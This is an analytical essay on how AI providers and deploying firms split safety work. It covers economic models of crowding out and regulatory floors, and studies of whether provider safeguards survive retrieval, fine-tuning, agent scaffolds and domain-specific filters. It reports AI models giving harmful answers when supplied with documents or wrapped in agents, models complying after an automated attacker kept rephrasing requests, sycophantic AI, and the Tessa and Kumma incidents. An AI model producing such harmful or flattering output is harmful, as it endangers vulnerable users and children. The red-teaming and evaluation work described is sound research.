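*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, but the model applies equally well to lenders. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. The provider and the firms can both make accidents rarer by collecting data for safety training.

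The provider collects *n* data points, and each lender collects *k* of its own. The provider's data are less relevant to any particular lender's business, so they count for less:

effective safety = k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures transferability, or how well the provider's general work carries over to the lender's task. The lender sees what the provider has done and then chooses *k*. Each extra data point prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so at some total the next point costs more than it saves. Call that total *k_m*. The lender makes up whatever the provider has left undone:

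k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In Tsoy's model, accident costs are proportional to b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where *b* is the size of the safety penalty and β is how quickly more data reduces it. Tsoy derives k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where *A* is how strongly a lender's profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a data point. Lenders therefore aim for a *k_m* that rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the price of data.

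Suppose that *k_m* is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so that the provider's contribution is the square root of its effort.

| Provider's data points (n) | Provider's contribution (√n) | Lender's effort (k) | Effective safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Between the top two rows, the lender cuts its own effort by one unit for each unit the provider contributes, so applicants are no safer. Total safety starts to rise only after the lender's effort reaches zero.

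### Why the provider may do too little

Collecting 2,500 data points can be worthwhile even if it saves each lender only 50, because the same points serve every customer. Suppose 100 lenders use the model, *k_m* is still 100, and a data point costs the same whoever collects it. By Tsoy's formula, the cheapest division of the work is then (100 × 0.5)² = 2,500 points from the provider and 50 from each lender, or 7,500 in all.

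The provider will not choose to invest 2,500 points on its own, because it invests before negotiating fees and gets only part of what its work saves the lenders. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, it keeps half the gain and invests (100 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 625 points. This contributes 25 units of safety, each lender adds 75, and the total bill rises to 8,125 points. If the provider charges per token, it invests even less. The lenders would collectively be willing to pay for more provider effort, but each negotiates separately, and no single lender's fee covers the benefit to the others.

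In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making anyone less safe, because the lenders make up the difference. With 400 lenders, the provider's contribution would reach 100 and it would do all the work itself. Beyond that point, any underinvestment would reduce safety, because the lenders would no longer make up for it. It is less clear whether the provider would then underinvest, because competition encourages it to do more. A lender with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals, so each lender values safety more than the industry as a whole does, and some of that extra value reaches the provider through fees.

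Tsoy judges whether investment in safety is "too little" mainly by industry profit and by a measure of welfare that excludes direct harm to consumers from accidents. Including that harm, as an appendix does, usually strengthens the case for investment if safety work can prevent most of it, but can weaken the case if much of it is unavoidable, because greater safety makes services cheaper, which increases their use and so exposure to the remaining harm.

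### Minimum standards in Tsoy's model

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the finished product or for the provider's model. The table continues the example of 100 lenders and a provider that, without a floor, would choose 625 data points.

| Rule | Provider's data points | Each lender's effort | Effective safety | Total data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 75 | 100 | 8,125 |
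| Lenders' products must reach 80 | 625 | 75 | 100 | 8,125 |
| Lenders' products must reach 150 | 625 | 125 | 150 | 13,125 |
| Provider must collect 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 | 100 | 7,500 |
| Provider must collect 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 200 | 40,000 |

A weak floor on lenders has no effect because they already exceed it. A moderate floor on the provider quadruples its effort but makes applicants no safer, although the same level of safety costs less. A regulator that measured only the provider's effort could easily mistake the increase for a safety gain. A strong floor on either party increases safety but reduces profits, so lenders might stop using the model or the provider might leave the market.

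Tsoy finds that if a regulator splits the existing liability between the provider and the lenders, safety and profits stay the same. Only the fees change, because the provider charges more to cover its new risk. Shavell's compensated cyclist, by contrast, stops taking care. The results differ because the provider and the lender in this version of Tsoy's model bargain over the lender's safety effort as well as the fee, while drivers and cyclists can't bargain this way. A lender that accepts standard terms, and whose testing nobody checks, is arguably closer to the cyclist.

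### When duties on deployers let the provider slacken

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a safety duty on deployers can also crowd out the provider's safety work, and that the finished product can end up less safe than with no regulation.

In their simplest example, the provider brings the product to safety level *g* at a cost of g². The deployer then raises it to level *s* at a cost of (s − g)². The finished product earns revenue equal to *s*, which the two share equally:

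provider's payoff = s/2 − g²

deployer's payoff = s/2 − (s − g)²

Each party adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50. Each party receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a payoff of 0.1875.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 it already reaches. The provider can now invest nothing and leave the deployer to reach 0.49 alone. This costs the deployer 0.49² = 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays in business. The provider gets 0.245 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before the rule. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

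Laufer and colleagues' own proof derives 0.49 differently. It lets the provider and deployer choose a new revenue split once they know the rule, and they pick the one that maximizes their combined payoff. The provider's share rises from a half to 351/400, or about 88 per cent, and it invests 0.245, slightly less than the original 0.25. The deployer's profit falls to zero. So the rule backfires even when the split can change, but the provider withdraws completely only if the split stays at half.

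A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more if the split stays equal. The provider gains by withdrawing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, that is, when the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety from 0.50 to 0.38, a loss of almost a quarter, while a floor of 0.37 would change nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak floor on the deployer backfires for any fixed split that gives both parties a share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the parties could invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that floors just below the unregulated level could backfire.

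Floors on both parties can have the opposite effect. Suppose regulation requires the provider to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each party then spends 0.25 and receives 0.5, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and the product is twice as safe. Without regulation, neither does this much because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half the benefit. The deployer could promise to do more if the provider did, but once the provider has invested, the deployer does best by breaking the promise. Regulation makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

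The AI Act's high-risk rules loosely resemble minimum safety levels for both the provider and the deployer, which is the better arrangement in this model. The match is loose because many of the deployer's duties require a procedure rather than a level of safety.

### Why one model backfires and the other does not

Tsoy says the two papers disagree because the earlier one assumes quadratic costs and does not directly model competition between deployers or the bargaining process. This is only partly convincing, since Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining. The models differ in when bargaining happens and in what the deployer does if the provider withdraws.

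In Tsoy's model, the lenders top up to 100 whatever the provider does, so a floor of 80 never makes them do more and the provider gains nothing from it. In the other model, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the provider does. Without a floor, a provider that withdrew would reduce the product to 0.25 and lower its own income. The floor protects the provider from that loss at the deployer's expense.

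The timing of the bargain affects the provider's incentive to invest. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so if it has done less work, each lender has more left to do and will pay less for the model. In the backfiring example, the parties agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the provider can cut its effort without losing its share.

In the example, a safety floor no longer backfires if the provider invests first and the two then agree on a flat fee that splits the remaining gain equally. This holds even though costs are still quadratic and there is still only one deployer. The deployer now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.50, while the provider still invests 0.25. Unregulated safety is therefore 0.75, and no floor below that level reduces it.

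Real contracts have features of both. A provider has usually trained its model before a lender signs up, as in Tsoy's version. But it can keep changing its filters and models during a contract whose price is already fixed, and the backfiring result is then more relevant. That result applies most clearly to a deployer with a strict legal duty, a long contract and no say over the provider's updates.

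### If neither effort can replace the other

Both papers add the two efforts together, so a unit of safety from one party is as good as a unit from the other. This is reasonable for some faults. For example, if the chatbot might insult an applicant, either the provider's filter or the lender's could stop the message.

When a lender's chatbot quotes interest rates, the situation is close to a weakest-link model, in which safety equals the smaller of the provider's and the lender's contributions. The provider's model has to interpret the question correctly, and the lender has to supply the right rate table and check that the chatbot reads it correctly. If either part fails, the applicant gets the wrong answer.

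The next table reworks the earlier example on that basis, with the same costs and limit of 100 on what the lender is willing to do. An informed lender knows that its effort has to match the provider's, while a mistaken lender still believes that the two efforts are added together.

| Provider's data points | Provider's contribution | Informed lender's effort | Safety | Mistaken lender's effort | Safety |
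|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the provider increases its work from 2,500 to 10,000 data points, the informed lender doubles its own effort, but the mistaken lender stops and safety falls from 50 to zero. The zeros are extreme because one party's work alone produces no safety in a strict weakest-link model, but the changes would go in the same direction in milder versions.

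Most deployments face both kinds of fault. An extension of Tsoy's model partly addresses this by giving each safety property its own transferability, ρ. If the lender's target stays at 100 for each property and the provider collects 10,000 data points for each, the provider contributes 100 for insults, where ρ is 0.5, and the lender does nothing. For misquoted rates, where ρ is 0.1, the provider contributes about 2.5 and the lender contributes the remaining 97.5.

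Rational crowding out should therefore be selective. Lenders that understand their situation would drop the tests that the provider's work replaces and keep the ones for their own products. If deployers' records showed them dropping both kinds at once, misunderstanding would explain it better than economizing. Checking which tests were dropped is therefore more useful than looking for a fall in total testing.

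### What the models leave out

The models assume that deployers notice harm and pay for it. A lender may do neither if its chatbot discourages people who would have qualified for a loan, because those people leave. In Tsoy's formula, this hidden harm has the same effect as a smaller *b*. If β is 1, the lender's target varies with the square root of *b*, so a lender that accounts for only a quarter of the true cost aims for 50 instead of 100. A provider with 2,500 data points already supplies 50. The lender would have done half the work but now does none, so safety is half what it would have been. Because the lender appears to be meeting its target, the provider's safeguards make this loss harder to notice, although they didn't cause it.

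These papers also assume that enforcement is easier than it is in practice. Tsoy assumes perfect audits backed by sufficiently large fines, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for falling below a floor. Real penalties often fail to reach those who cause harm. Shavell calculates that if an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, damages must be 1/*q* times the harm to give it the right incentive. If only one in twenty misled applicants complained, a lender would have to pay each complainant twenty times the loss. Small firms could not afford such sums, and a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

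Regulators and courts can also observe only some kinds of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. No court could establish this, so the negligence rule gives drivers no reason to look more often. An authority can check whether a bank has appointed an overseer much more easily than whether the overseer reads the files. A minimum requirement for documented effort could still let deployers reduce the care they do not record.

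The most serious omission from both economic models of AI is deployers' false confidence in their provider. In both, deployers know exactly how much safety work the provider has done and how much it benefits them. Economists can model mistaken or conflicting beliefs. For example, Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, extends the accident model to an injurer and a victim who disagree about the probability of harm, and finds that the best liability rule depends on which of them thinks harm is more likely.

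Under Tsoy's equation, such a mistake could greatly reduce safety even if the two efforts do add up. Suppose lenders believe that ρ is 0.5, perhaps because the provider's test results look good, but it is only 0.25 for their own loans. With almost no provider effort, each lender does nearly everything itself and safety is about 100. If the provider collects 2,500 data points, lenders credit it with 50 and supply the other 50, but the provider's true contribution is about 7, so safety is 57. At 10,000 data points, lenders stop contributing and safety is 10. At 40,000, it recovers only to 14. In this version, the provider's extra work makes applicants much less safe, as critics of absorption fear. The result depends on the gap between how well deployers believe general safeguards transfer to a particular use and how well they actually do, which researchers can test directly.

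## Whether general safeguards hold in a particular use

Researchers can test how well general safeguards transfer by giving a model the same harmful requests twice, once as the provider supplies it and once inside something like a deployer's product. If the answers are worse in the second case, the setting caused the change. Because these comparisons measure outcomes, they can show how much a deployer risks by assuming that the provider's tests cover its own use, but not whether deployers have stopped checking.

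The tests cover two kinds of safeguard. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also supply separate filters, called guardrails, which are often small language models themselves. A deployer can weaken the trained refusals by changing what the model reads or how it works. A filter is harder to weaken, but it may not cover the harm that worries the deployer.

### Adding the deployer's documents

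Many company chatbots search the deployer's documents, such as a lender's rate tables, and pass the closest matches to the model along with the customer's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it generally makes answers more accurate.

Giving a model documents to draw on can make its answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study done at Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automated judge decided which answers were unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe answers when they had the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.3 per cent to 9.2 per cent, and the number of risk categories in which it failed rose from seven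 to all 16.

Only 5.3 per cent of the retrieved document sets contained harmful material, the most obvious possible cause. For five of the models, the table separates the sets with harmful material from those without it.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With harmless documents | With harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
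| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that models used harmless facts for harmful ends. One model used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. Models also gave dangerous information from their own knowledge that they had not given when asked directly, despite instructions to use only the documents. A plausible but untested explanation is that retrieval products instruct models to summarise the supplied documents, whereas the models learned to refuse in a different setting.

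Gemma's improvement is misleading because it also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions that it should have been able to answer from the documents, so it was partly bad at reading them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety did hold up. The ranking of the models by safety also stayed mostly the same, so a deployer who chooses a safer model can still expect a safer product.

A later experiment makes the result for harmless documents look less general. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five small open models and chose the documents themselves rather than using a search engine. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below it, one did so slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B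 got clearly worse. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information. Refusals of that kind aren't a reliable safeguard, since they last only until someone adds a document containing the answer.

The two experiments suggest that a deployer should worry most about what its documents contain. A chemical supplier's technical library might include information about explosives, unlike a lender's rate tables. However, neither experiment measured whether a chatbot gets the deployer's own facts right, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out legal and medical advice because it depends too much on context. They also tested no commercial models, because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. A deployer repeating the experiment on its own product could face the same restriction.

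### Harms that general categories leave out

A filter can catch only the risks its categories describe. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), also at Bloomberg, tested four openly available filters on messages from four red-teaming exercises against financial question-answering products. Annotators used a list of risks written for investment firms and their technology suppliers, and judged 5,898 of the 10,400 questions unsafe. To measure false alarms, experts wrote another 649 questions like those customers ordinarily ask.

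Each filter ran twice, first with its maker's default instructions and then with instructions rewritten to describe the financial risks.

| Filter | Unsafe questions caught, default | Ordinary questions blocked, default | Unsafe caught, rewritten | Ordinary blocked, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
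| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

An investment firm whose chatbot answers "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund of US shares, may be breaking the rules on financial advice, but a filter that checks for violence and hate would not flag the question. A conscientious deployer would likely try rewriting the filter's instructions, but this mostly did not help. The original Llama Guard got worse, two other filters barely improved, and ShieldGemma caught more only by blocking a third of ordinary requests.

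The low catch rates partly reflect the breadth of Bloomberg's list, which counts jailbreak attempts and off-topic questions as unsafe. These filters were not designed to catch off-topic questions. But they also performed poorly in the category closest to what they were designed for, which covers things like violence, weapons and crime. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 in its maker's tests but 0.34 on Bloomberg's examples in that category. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

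In medicine, small versions of some of the same filters did far better. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous questions in clinical language, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a third open filter caught roughly 95 to 99 per cent of them. This is probably because poisoning someone is a general harm however the question is worded, while recommending a fund is a harm only in certain businesses.

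The successful filters also blocked between 4 and 7 per cent of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, including one about which sedative doses suppress breathing in intensive care and how to prevent it. Adding Llama Guard 3 to a Llama model cut its unsafe answers from 1.6 to 0.1 per cent, but the model's score for giving safe and useful guidance fell from 96 to 1 out of 100. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2 per cent of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones. A single setting chosen by the provider would not suit both a hospital and a homework app.

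Some medical harms can't be detected without the patient's details. *MedGuardBench* (2026) contains 5,001 prescriptions for 87 drugs, written for particular patients. A dose that suits one person could be dangerous for another with failing kidneys, so a filter has to check the drug against the patient's record. On data from real patients, two general models and the general filter Qwen3Guard identified the correct hazard between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. MedGemma, a model already trained on medical material, did so 89 to 93 per cent of the time without any special preparation. A provider can therefore close this gap if it builds its safeguards for medicine.

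*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 filters in Singapore on 1,341 texts, each in Singlish (the local English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Qwen3Guard had the best average score, 82 out of 100, and an open filter from OpenAI also reached 82. Amazon's commercial filter scored 67 in Singlish, 18 in Malay and below 1 in both Chinese and Tamil. Microsoft's averaged 66.

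About a fifth of the Singapore texts came from a program that searched for wording to fool five filters, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's, so it is unfair to compare those five with filters the program didn't target. But this doesn't explain why Amazon's filter did so much worse in Chinese, because the program searched in Singlish and the Chinese texts are translations of the same content. Most of the filters also mistook a common Singlish expression of frustration, about jumping onto the railway track, for a serious threat of self-harm.

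So a filter can transfer well across languages but hardly at all to individual prescriptions. A single score for a safeguard would not show this difference, which is a reason to prefer the version of Tsoy's model that gives each safety property its own transferability.

### Further training and added tools

Deployers and downstream providers also fine-tune models, training them further on examples from their own field. Research from 2023 found that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are not malicious. The problem persists, but its size now appears to vary widely. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of their medical questions, while one medical version of the model did so for 61.2 per cent and another for 4.8 per cent. Both groups of developers could truthfully describe their product as a respected model adapted for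 medicine, so a hospital choosing between them could learn which gave more unsafe answers only from tests of the finished versions.

Agents raise a similar problem even when the model isn't retrained. An agent is a language model with software that gives it instructions, connects it to tools and lets it work through several steps. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) placed four OpenAI models inside five agent set-ups built for scientific research. They made 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, tried each three times, and counted a request as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each set-up added to the bare model's failure rate when the requests were undisguised.

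| Agent set-up | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.2 failed on one request when tested alone and on 36 inside DrugAgent. The model's weights, which hold what it learned in training, were identical in both cases. Lee and colleagues could not identify which part of the surrounding software was responsible. They recommend testing the complete agent, and testing it again whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

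GPT-6-Luna resisted plain requests in every set-up (right-hand column), including the one in which GPT-5.2's safeguards had failed. It was less secure against a persistent attacker. When a program kept rephrasing each request in light of the model's replies, GPT-6-Luna complied with 2 per cent of requests when used on its own and 8 to 30 per cent inside the agents.

### Where the provider's work carries over

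Other results also support relying on a strong general model. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to about two of the 1,100 medical questions (0.2 per cent), a lower rate than any specialised medical model in the comparison. A related GPT model graded the answers and may have been lenient, but leniency could hardly explain the whole gap between 0.2 and 61.2 per cent.

However, newer or more expensive models are not always safer. GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 4.1 per cent, which was higher than GPT-5.3's. Grok-4.3 failed on 8.7 per cent of questions on average, but on 75.5 per cent of those that presented chemical or biological weapons as medicine, and these produced about 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers. A deployer running a toxicology service could not ignore that weakness, though one whose work does not involve the subject might reasonably do so. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents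 in simulated tasks, also found that newer versions were safer within some model families, by varying amounts.

Safety training can also generalise across tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defence for agents that its developers prepared using 55 tasks on a computer's file system. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on eight other kinds of software, including a database, a code-hosting service and online shops. Across three families of models, attacks succeeded at most 13.3 per cent of the time on any of the eight, and they never succeeded against one of the models. This is direct evidence against the view that every new setting needs its own safeguard. However, the harmful aims were probably similar across tools, and a deployer's unwritten business rule would be a harder test.

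Specialised products do not always outperform the general models they compete with. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared leading general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI products that doctors use to look up evidence, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026). According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4 per cent of medical licensing questions correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4. On realistic health conversations, the best general model scored 88.0 per cent and the two clinical products just over 60.

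*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over the study, which both companies criticized. Peer reviewers had pointed out that the general models may have been trained on the published test questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries and had doctors rank the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Two outside experts found this the most convincing part of the study, though one thought the general models' fluent style would have helped them. A later preprint reached the opposite result. OpenEvidence was involved in collecting its data and paying the doctors who judged it.

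Harm avoidance was only one of the things the doctors ranked, so the dispute is mostly about the quality of answers. It still undermines the assumption that a product built for a field must be safer there than the general model. However, in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), MedGPT, whose developers designed it around clinical safety, scored consistently well on safety, while every general model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. The specialist developer's aims seem to matter more than specialisation itself.

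### Two failures in use

Laboratory tests use invented requests, while incidents show what happened to real products. A single incident can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the products that avoided it.

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The deployer was the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, which began offering it in February 2022. The company Cass supplied the system. According to WIRED, Tessa grew out of research that included a 2021 study, which found that a chatbot could reduce women's concerns about weight and body shape. NPR (2023) reported that the version studied could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies, because the researchers thought AI was not ready for these users.

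Cass then changed the product. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI and could compose new replies. In late May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell and the psychologist Alexis Conason published weight-loss advice from Tessa of a kind that can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace its helpline staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023). Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of about 2,500 users had received such advice.

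Researchers had tested Tessa carefully, but Cass had since replaced part of what they tested. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused it. Either way, the new feature had probably been running for at least five months before two members of the public exposed it. If NEDA had sent Tessa the same few dozen questions every month, it would very likely have noticed that the replies no longer matched the script.

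NEDA may have had good evidence without knowing that it was out of date, so the case doesn't show that Cass's work made NEDA careless. This can happen to a diligent deployer as easily as to a lazy one, because any provider that hosts its system can change it overnight.

As far as the public record shows, the toy company FoloToy had no such evidence. It sold Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported on its own conversations with the bear. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Kumma gave guidance on where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and escalated into graphic sexual talk. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident.

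A general chatbot should tell an adult where people keep matches, but the same answer is dangerous when a teddy bear gives it to a small child. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o thoroughly without testing how it talks to small children as a teddy bear. FoloToy could have tested that. It is unclear whether it tried to before selling the bear, but it told PIRG that it was carrying out an "end-to-end safety audit" only after PIRG had raised its concerns. The documented test of the finished toy was done by PIRG, which had no part in the supply chain.

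OpenAI told NPR (2025) that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, had announced an internal audit. The suspension shows that a provider can act against a customer's product once someone else has found the fault. The suspension didn't keep the bear off the market for long. A news report carried by LexisNexis found Kumma still on sale on FoloToy's website at the same price of $99, now running on a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG's findings concerned the bear with OpenAI's model, so the toy needed testing again with the new one.

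## Do people check less when someone else has checked?

The Kumma case can't show whether FoloToy would have tested more if OpenAI had done less. Randomised experiments could show whether an assurance makes people check less, but the closest existing ones mostly measure related things, such as trust or confidence, instead of checking itself. Studies of children's apps give a more realistic picture of how companies behave when a larger company polices their work, but the policing wasn't randomly assigned.

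### Certificates, proofs and warnings

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and had to decide how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Each person read about one of four advisers, picked at random. Three were the same automated "robo-adviser", presented with no assurance, with a certificate from TÜV (a German body best known for inspecting cars), or with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth was a certified human.

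| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed people's trust in the robo-adviser or how much money they gave it. Tausch and colleagues highlight the higher median amount for the proven version. The averages are a better guide because many people answered in round numbers, so a few different answers could move the median by thousands of euros. A rough calculation from the averages puts the effect of the proof at between €3,000 less and €12,000 more than no assurance, so a modest effect is still possible.

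The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better (3.30 on a five-point scale, against 2.95 with no assurance), which could be a mild form of false confidence. News of results had a far larger effect. People who then learned the adviser had made money trusted it 1.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) more than people who learned it had lost money, although the text also attributed the result to the market. A lender that judged its chatbot by its results would trust it until a failure came to light, which might never happen.

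The null result is limited evidence about deployers. The money was imaginary, so participants lost no real money by choosing carelessly. They were also told that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which is a much franker message than Salesforce's line about moving faster.

Earlier research on seals, reviewed by Tausch and colleagues, is mixed. A 2024 experiment found that AI certification labels had no effect on trust, while a study of online shops found that seals increased it. Most worrying, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that a seal covering a website's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products themselves. A deployer making the same mistake would assume that a certificate for the provider's management also covered the chatbot. But one person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels,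 doubted that he could rely on a label about something so specific.

Warnings seem to have little effect on behaviour either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees. Some saw no label, and others saw a plain notice that this was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about its possible impact. The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust in the AI by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. The plain notice did not significantly change how people saw the AI. Microsoft's instruction to customers to do their own testing is a similar message and may not produce much testing.

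### Programmers and protective software

An AI system that writes code does work that would otherwise have required the programmer to think about security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

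This result is consistent with false confidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the assistant's own mistakes could have made the code worse even if people checked it as carefully as before. Current assistants also write far better code than those of 2022, so the security finding is a poor guide to today's products. The overconfidence finding may hold up better, since better code gives people more reason to stop reading it.

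Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because they feel protected. *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), by Christin, Egelman and colleagues, reports a possible case in computer security. In their experiment, which paid people small sums to download and run an unknown program, 17.6 per cent of the 766 participants with security software had malicious software on their computers, compared with 11.6 per cent of the 199 without it. The researchers suggested that people with protection behave more riskily. But they had not assigned the security software at random, and some participants may have installed it because their computers were already infected.

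### How providers word a choice

Many app developers earn money by adding an advertising company's software development kit, a package of ready-made code, to their apps. On a page designed by the advertising company, the developer chooses between personalised advertisements, which use data about each user, and non-personalised ones. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) describes the page for Google's AdMob, where Google had already selected personalised advertisements and the other option was partly out of sight.

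In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) tested whether the wording of this choice matters. They showed 400 people with app development experience one of six wordings each and had them choose for an imaginary game and an imaginary personal finance app.

| How the page described the options | Chose personalised advertisements |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 69% |
| Higher or lower revenue | 75% |
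| A tag that users would see in the app store | 61% |
| Higher revenue against higher privacy | 55% |
| Restricted or unrestricted data processing | 49% |
| Higher or lower user privacy | 31% |

Only the last two wordings differed significantly from the neutral one. With the privacy wording, the share of people choosing non-personalised advertisements rose from 31 to 69 per cent, a little more than double. Tahaei and colleagues report that this wording made people 11 times more likely to choose them, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model.

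The experiment varied the wording and did not preselect either option, so it doesn't measure the effect of a default. It does show that a provider can change how well a deployer protects its users without taking over any of the deployer's work. The developers also paid surprisingly little attention to context. For the finance app, 57 per cent chose personalised advertisements, the same share as for the game, although the finance app would hold far more sensitive data.

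None of these experiments varies a provider's assurance and then measures how an organisation checks the product. A direct test would plant faults in a chatbot, offer it to real lenders, include a certificate for a random half of them, and count the tests each lender ran before buying. Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professional buyers, who may understand an assurance better than the public.

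### When an outside check deserves trust

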